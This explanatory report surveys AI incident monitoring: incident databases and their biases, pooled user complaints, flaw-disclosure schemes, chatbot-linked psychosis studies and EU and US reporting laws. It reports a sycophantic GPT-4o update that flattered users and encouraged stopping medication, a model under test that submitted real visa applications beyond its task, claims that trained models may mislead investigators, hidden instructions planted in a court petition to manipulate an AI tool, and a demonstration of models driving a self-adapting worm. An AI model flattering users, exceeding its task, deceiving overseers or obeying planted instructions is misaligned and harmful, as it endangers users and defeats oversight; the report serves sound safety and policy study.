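A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen, and for this purpose it doesn't matter how many other cases a database has missed. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 contains several that few developers would have put on a list:

- Scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Three months later another Florida family, also looking for a lost dog, received a similar request.
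- Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly called a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake. Grok and Google's Gemini also attributed a real photograph of graves, taken after a strike on a school in Iran, to unrelated disasters.
- A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions intended to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu.
- An apparently AI-generated picture misled the authorities in the South Korean city of Daejeon while they were searching for an escaped wolf.

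The Grok and Gemini cases illustrate a side effect of using chatbots to check for fake pictures. A chatbot's answer can persuade people who are worried about fakes that a real picture is fake. Someone testing how well a chatbot spots deepfakes might overlook this error by concentrating on the fakes it misses.

It is harder to tell whether the companies had anticipated any of this, because an entry doesn't show what was on their lists. Journalists had also written about the incidents before the database's editors noticed them. But a single local report about a puppy looks like an oddity, and a reader has reason to suspect a new type of fraud only after seeing the second report.

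Atherton sorted the 148 additions into ten groups and notes that many resemble those in earlier roundups. The largest groups are scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25) and errors in legal and other formal records (19). Only five entries concern pricing, employment and other economic harms, which are often too diffuse to make the news.

### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database depends heavily on the English-language press, and Richards and colleagues describe its reports as almost exclusively in English. In May 2024, the eight sources that had supplied the most reports were all American or British, led by the *Guardian* with 143 reports. The AIAAIC repository was similarly skewed. The United States was the only country listed in 47% of its entries, and the United Kingdom came next with 6.5%.

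The database also depends on a few people. Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents, with Atherton alone responsible for 23%. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but four named individuals accounted for about half of the database. Their choice of reading can change the totals considerably. In 2026, after reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 additions in his May–July roundup concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in the political group. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. The search was still worthwhile, because the international press had given many of these cases little or no attention.

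Reports can also be slow to appear. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between self-driving incidents and the reports about them. Its fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. The editors may then take much longer to add the case. The same roundup includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Because of these delays, the most recent months nearly always show fewer incidents than they will once the late cases are added.

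Companies seldom explain what went wrong. In 2023 the editors began tagging official responses from the developers and deployers of the systems involved. By March 2025 they had tagged responses to 48 of the 962 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five of the tagged reports were official, proactive responses. The others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or comments that a company had given to a journalist. Even the five official responses gave no details of what the company had learned or would do differently. One of them was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Transport accidents are an exception. One researcher used official investigators' reports to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash.

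Finally, a single entry can cover one harm or thousands. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while each of the Florida dog owners has a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the database for their example harm, chatbots' mishandling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many people were affected. Three others reported safety tests in which a researcher played the user.

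### Comparison with compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the database with a fuller record. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, used these records to test whether the database alone could show how a harm was developing.

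They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete data, and defined six for AI incidents:

1. No evidenced occurrence. Nobody has recorded a case, which may mean only that nobody has detected one.
2. Rare occurrence. Cases appear now and then, with no sustained growth.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated. Cases increase faster than use of the technology.
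4. Endemic, unmitigated. The rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated. Cases continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare, mitigated. Controls work, though some risk remains.

A regulator might lightly monitor a harm in the first two phases and send investigators during the third or fourth. The researchers adjusted the counts for reporting delays, then assigned each month a phase based on how far its count was above or below the long-run average and whether the three-month trend was rising. For self-driving cars, they classified a month as endemic and unmitigated if its count was at least 0.3 standard deviations above average and the trend was not rising.

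The database and the DMV records hardly agreed. In the months that both covered, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents and the DMV between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship at all. Moving the database's series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised this to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant. The assigned phases matched in 15.3% of months, whereas chance would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

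κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The researchers also used software to look for abrupt changes in each series. It found five in the DMV data and three in the database, two of which coincided with changes in the DMV data.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. Its 75 self-driving incidents included some outside California, as well as crashes of Teslas that human drivers were meant to be supervising, so the two sources covered different cars. The DMV also records collisions too minor for journalists to report. The database might correlate better with serious collisions, which the researchers didn't test separately. Still, it was a very poor guide to the number of collisions in California.

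Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of incidents by the miles driven over the four years from December 2020, the period for which they had mileage data. The raw count was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. They take this as a sign that fleet growth, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents. But the decline had a p-value of 0.274, so a constant rate would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. There is no sign in these figures that the cars became more dangerous per mile, but the decline isn't enough to establish that they became safer.

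### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software can't determine the phase from the database alone, and that people who know the field should determine it, using the statistics as an aid. To show how such people could help, they read the database's reports on California and picked out three turning points. The first was a Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016. The second was a June 2022 crash involving Cruise, a competitor whose arrival put many more cars on the road. The third was in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, after which the company left the market. They say that two of the most important changes in the DMV data can be identified from this history.

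The evidence for this is thin. The nearest changes the software found in the DMV data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the Cruise events. Working only from the database, the same software had already matched two other DMV changes to the month. The paper refers to an informed panel of experts, but the only reading it describes is by the researchers. They don't report choosing their dates before they saw the DMV results, and they acknowledge that their turning points mark changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A better test would give outside experts the news reports without the DMV data and score their dates by the rule used for the software's dates.

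The second case study concerns deepfakes, for which no official count exists. The researchers took 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted the counts for media attention and for the availability of deepfake tools. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake", and availability by the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. Each star lost half its weight every two years. The raw count did not surge until 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and then stayed about 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline for 43 months. The jump remained when they changed the half-life of the stars and several other settings.

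The cause of the March 2022 change is less clear. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, too late to explain it. In addition, GitHub stars measure programmers' interest, and a scammer who uses a commercial app doesn't add any. The series adjusted for stars could therefore rise because more people were making deepfakes, even if each deepfake was no more likely to do harm.

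The choice of phase also took some judgement. The researchers' six-phase rules put the months since March 2022 in the "endemic, mitigated" phase, but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. The change is reasonable and supports their view that the rules need an interpreter, but a different interpreter could have kept the milder label.

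Such labels can spread quickly. In February 2026, a post on the database's blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* described the post as a study that had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale".

### Estimating what two databases have missed

The overlap between two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish they catch on one day, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

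Suppose one database has 300 incidents from a particular year, another has 400, and 60 incidents are in both. The first database has then caught 60 of the second one's 400, or 15%. If it caught the same share of all the incidents that happened, its 300 entries are 15% of the total:

N = 300 × 400 / 60 = 2,000

Together, the two databases contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 are missing from both. Allowing for chance variation in the overlap, the 95% range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

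The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This assumption fails when the databases rely on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 2,000 incidents, of which 400 received heavy coverage and 1,600 very little. If the first database contains half of the prominent incidents and one in 16 of the obscure ones, it lists 200 + 100 = 300. If the second contains 60% and 10%, it lists 240 + 160 = 400. The expected overlap is 120 prominent incidents and 10 obscure ones, so the formula gives 300 × 400 / 130, or about 920, less than half the true number. The estimate is too low because the prominent incidents inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

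Like the Good–Turing estimate, the formula leaves out incidents that nobody reports. The result would have been the same if another 8,000 incidents had happened without reaching the news.

Databases also copy from each other. AIAAIC was one of the seven leading submitters to the AI Incident Database, with 25 incidents. If the first database in the first example had copied 20 of the 60 shared incidents from the second, it would have only 280 independently found incidents, 40 of them shared, and the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,800.

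Other errors make the estimate too high. If the analysts fail to recognise 20 of the shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the overlap shrinks to 40 and the estimate rises to 3,000. Entries that only one of the databases would accept, such as the OECD's record of Musk's warning, have the same effect. Analysts therefore have to apply one definition to both lists and check the matches by hand. These steps don't correct for unreported cases, which analysts can only find through a source that doesn't depend on news coverage, such as reports sent directly by the people harmed.

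## Reports from users, affected people and outside researchers

Most bad experiences with AI systems are too minor or too private to reach a newspaper. A doctor may notice that an AI note-taking tool keeps garbling drug schedules, or a woman may watch her husband become convinced that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. Such problems can still be found if people have somewhere to report them and somebody compares the reports.

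### Pooling complaints

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting people's reports of specific experiences with one AI system. An administrator would combine the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns in them would lead to action.

Anyone the system affects may report a problem, including people who have never used it, such as loan applicants or the relatives of a chatbot's users. The information a report asks for depends on the harm. A scheme for detecting bias in lending might ask only for the applicant's demographic details and a claim of discrimination. Doctors reporting on an AI note-taker would send a comment, the AI's text and their edits to it. A chatbot user might attach a transcript, though some harms can only be understood from an account of what happened over several weeks.

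The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider. A developer knows when the system changed and can fix it, but it can ignore the results or keep them to itself. An outside group usually sees little beyond the reports, though it can go to the press or to court. It also needs money, and several such projects have closed.

The closest model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart, which seemed to be a risk for everyone. Later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, a pattern no one could have found from a single patient's report. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts would have found this pattern sooner if they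 had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

Pooling has to allow for the fact that some people complain more readily than others. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 25% of those who report an unfair refusal. If its members are at most twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, then equal treatment would give them at most

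2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 90) = 18% of the reports.

With 1,000 reports, 25% is far above what chance would produce. With 40 reports, it means ten from the group when up to seven were expected, and chance alone would produce ten or more over one time in six. Repeating the test after every new report also makes a false alarm more likely. Dai and colleagues' method for lending therefore uses a sequential test, which keeps the overall probability of a false alarm below a fixed level however often the administrator repeats the test.

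They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. In one hospital system, researchers grouped doctors' comments on an AI note-taker and, in preliminary results, found types of error that may affect patients' safety. An earlier project by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked YouTube viewers to flag videos they regretted watching. The pooled flags showed that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English, which no individual viewer could have known. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

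### Researchers who report flaws

Outside researchers can draw on the customs for reporting security holes in ordinary software. The finder usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Many companies also pay for such reports through "bug bounties". For AI, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that could violate a policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, a researcher can report a flaw before it has harmed anyone.

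In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that AI companies discouraged researchers from demonstrating safety flaws by implicitly threatening to ban those who did. In 2025 Longpre led a paper on disclosing AI flaws. According to Dai and colleagues, it reviewed the law, classified the existing methods and offered a sample reporting procedure.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to protect good-faith AI researchers. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue these researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service and supports them if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

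Rewards for reporting still favour security problems. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. By their count, model theft was in scope 90% of the time, harmful output 45% and invented facts 17%. Yet most publicly known incidents concern what systems write or show, so the policies tend to exclude the failures the public encounters most often.

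In March 2026, OpenAI widened its own scheme to pay for some safety problems that aren't security holes, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions on a user's behalf (OpenAI, 2026). Attacks that use text to hijack an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes a hijack that works once in a hundred attempts, which could still affect many people. Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are out of scope except in occasional private campaigns. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Under these rules, it would be hard to submit a slow change in how a chatbot treats lonely people.

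Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the channels existed. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers wanted to know the exact model version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Longpre and colleagues also found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

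Longpre and colleagues offer FLARE-AI as a remedy, a single form that can go to many developers, databases and security agencies at once. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first three questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. The form directs people reporting such material to the proper authorities instead. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

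### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented case of ordinary users exposing a side effect started on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, behaviour it calls sycophancy.

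The update's results on automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it.

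Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to a new model, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Managers relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. According to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

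The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to score well on such a test. OpenAI thinks the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

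Complaints spread online within days. Users posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had been in general use for roughly four days.

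OpenAI doesn't say how much the public complaints contributed to the decision, although its first account of the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this". Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter acted as a crude form of pooling, because they showed that many people had met the same problem and objected to it. Complaints about sycophancy spread easily there because the problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. A fault that affected only a few users or took weeks to develop would have been less likely to attract such attention.

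Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the effect itself was anticipated, but the company did not expect this update to make it so much worse.

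### From press stories to prevalence

A related problem took much longer to establish. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March 2025, before the flattering update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe.

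Newspapers and magazines then found people whose families had watched them lose touch with reality. By November the *New York Times* had counted nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, nine of these people were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life. The stories justified a search for more cases, but reporters had found these people through their crises and couldn't tell how many other users had similar trouble, or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

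In two cases, doctors could examine the patient and look for other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin could read excerpts from the chats, but the man had also taken drugs, which may explain why he fell ill. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. His chatbot use is therefore very unlikely to have started his illness, though it may have hindered his recovery.

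OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gave the first large estimate. It estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000.

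These figures finally expressed the problem as a share of users, but they measure distress among users whether or not ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI published no comparable rate for similar people who don't use chatbots. It also warned that small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably, and that catching enough real cases meant accepting some false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, and nobody corrected for this, false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

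Researchers outside the company searched medical records. A Danish team that included Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians who had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions checked the hospital's records of 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They searched for AI-related words, narrowed the results to people diagnosed with psychosis and read the notes of the 73 who remained, according to Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?", 2026). They judged that a chatbot had worsened the symptoms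 of 28.

| Source | People covered | What the count includes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Danish study | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Apparent harm of any psychiatric kind from chatbot use | 0.07% |
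| Vanderbilt study | 215,712 mental health patients, December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychotic symptoms that a chatbot appeared to worsen | 0.013% |

The two figures of 0.07% match by coincidence. One covers signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause, and the other covers harm that clinicians recorded. Both hospital figures are probably too low, because a patient's chatbot use appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg", though he also thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes.

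In 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot seemed from the records to amplify distorted beliefs that the patient already held, and in only three did it seem to set off symptoms in someone who had none. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. New patients may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also question them more closely about their recent lives. Neither study shows that chatbots cause psychosis.

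Chat logs provide the detail that hospital notes lack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported such experiences. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as travel faster than light, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The participants had come forward because of their experiences, so the logs can't show how common such experiences are, but they are useful for building tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 affected users into a test for long conversations and found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals. OpenAI had already added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests.

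### Missing and misleading reports

In March 2025, people wrote to OpenAI's leaders describing wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. A person with delusions may be happy with the chatbot and give every answer a thumbs-up, so they won't fill in a complaints form. Somebody else often has to report the problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts, of which 90 came from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with psychotic symptoms whose parents learned of her chatbot use only when they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages.

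Other people don't know there is anything to report, or can't reach the reporting tool. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. A patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker has no account with the company that made it, and so can't use a "report" button inside the product. Companies could tell people when an AI system has played a part in a decision and include a link for reports. An independent form that requires no account would also help, and FLARE-AI lets reporters withhold their identity. But its designers tested early versions with security researchers, and a worried parent may find such a form much harder to complete.

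Wei and Heim recommend several reporting channels for different groups. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary schemes, including separate ones for pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In a study of one emergency department, staff reported most of the incidents, but patients and their families identified some that staff had not. Wei and Heim also advise against combining a scheme meant for learning with one meant for punishment, because people won't report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Asking people in crisis may work better than waiting for a report. Østergaard wants clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients, which would also make the hospital figures more complete.

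The more open a reporting channel is, the more bad reports it attracts. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings, and reporters who try to manipulate the results. Honest people may also mistakenly blame a chatbot for a symptom with another cause. One remedy is to estimate the share of sound reports by verifying a random sample. If 20 of 50 check out, about 40% of the whole collection is probably sound, give or take 14 percentage points. A transcript can confirm what a chatbot wrote, but not what effect it had. Paying only for confirmed reports discourages made-up ones, but it also favours problems that are easy to confirm. Anonymity protects reporters but makes it harder to tell whether 500 reports came from 500 victims or one person.

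### Open models and agents

OpenAI could study and withdraw the flattering update because it ran ChatGPT on its own computers. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't observe most failures or recall the copies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes this its main argument for independent reporting. The paper, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to a New York law that covers only models above certain thresholds of cost and computing power.

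Matias and Zhang worry that a small model can be dangerous if it has enough freedom to act. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Half of the AI agent tools downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, and they want reports from everyone who supplies or deploys it. They also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, an agent's account of an accident is weak evidence, and reports from the people affected matter more.

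The Toronto worm was a demonstration, not an incident, and Matias and Zhang have no trial showing that small deployers would report their failures. They acknowledge that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose cheaper reporting tools, common standards for reports and investigations, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. A shop whose downloaded model gives customers dangerous advice may have no safety staff, and the developer will probably never find out unless the shop or a customer tells somebody.

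## Legal duties to monitor deployed systems and report incidents

A company has little reason to disclose that its chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, so some governments require companies to look for harm and report it. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had such requirements for general-purpose AI in July 2025. China requires providers to give users a way to report problems and to notify the government of illegal content. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering the most advanced models, and the US federal government began demanding reports in October 2026. The rules differ in who must report and when, what a report contains, who investigates and who learns the result.

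### High-risk systems in the EU

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act place duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The stated aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A provider could do this by tracking a fixed set of measures, without looking for unanticipated effects.

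Article 73 requires the provider to report any *serious incident*, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must investigate, but it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The national authority must act within seven days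 and notify the European Commission. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish anything.

These rules suit sudden, visible failures. A slight bias in a hiring tool could breach equality law for years without anyone becoming aware of an incident. The data that Article 72 requires might reveal the bias if somebody compared results between groups.

Neither article has much practical effect yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

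### General-purpose models in the EU

The models behind chatbots fall under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

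| What happened | First report due after the developer learns that its model was involved |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

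The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They also include patterns related to the incident, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

Under the code, signatories should also search news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and tell users and others how to report problems. Incidents found in the public sources described earlier can therefore end up in compulsory reports.

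Under the EU rules, the developer analyses the cause of an incident itself. The rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers, as Zaheed Kara points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

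### California and New York

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A threshold of this kind leaves out any capable model that somebody has trained more efficiently. Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

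- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

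The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public may also report incidents, according to the copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley. The maximum penalty for large developers is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state's attorney general can seek it in court.

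Developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They can submit these and their incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will send an annual anonymised summary to the legislature and the governor. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether no incidents have occurred, companies have reported them confidentially, or companies have ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

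New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish an annual review. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so the shorter deadline won't bring more kinds of incident to light. Arnold and Llerena add that such laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

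### The federal steps of late 2026

In early October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

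On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that uses the administration's name for AI, responded by demanding that companies across the industry "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and remedy the harm, which it called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the task force did not explain how officials would enforce this or punish a company that failed to report. It also did not define an incident or list what a report should contain. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute, so the demand's legal force is doubtful, though companies that want federal contracts may comply anyway.

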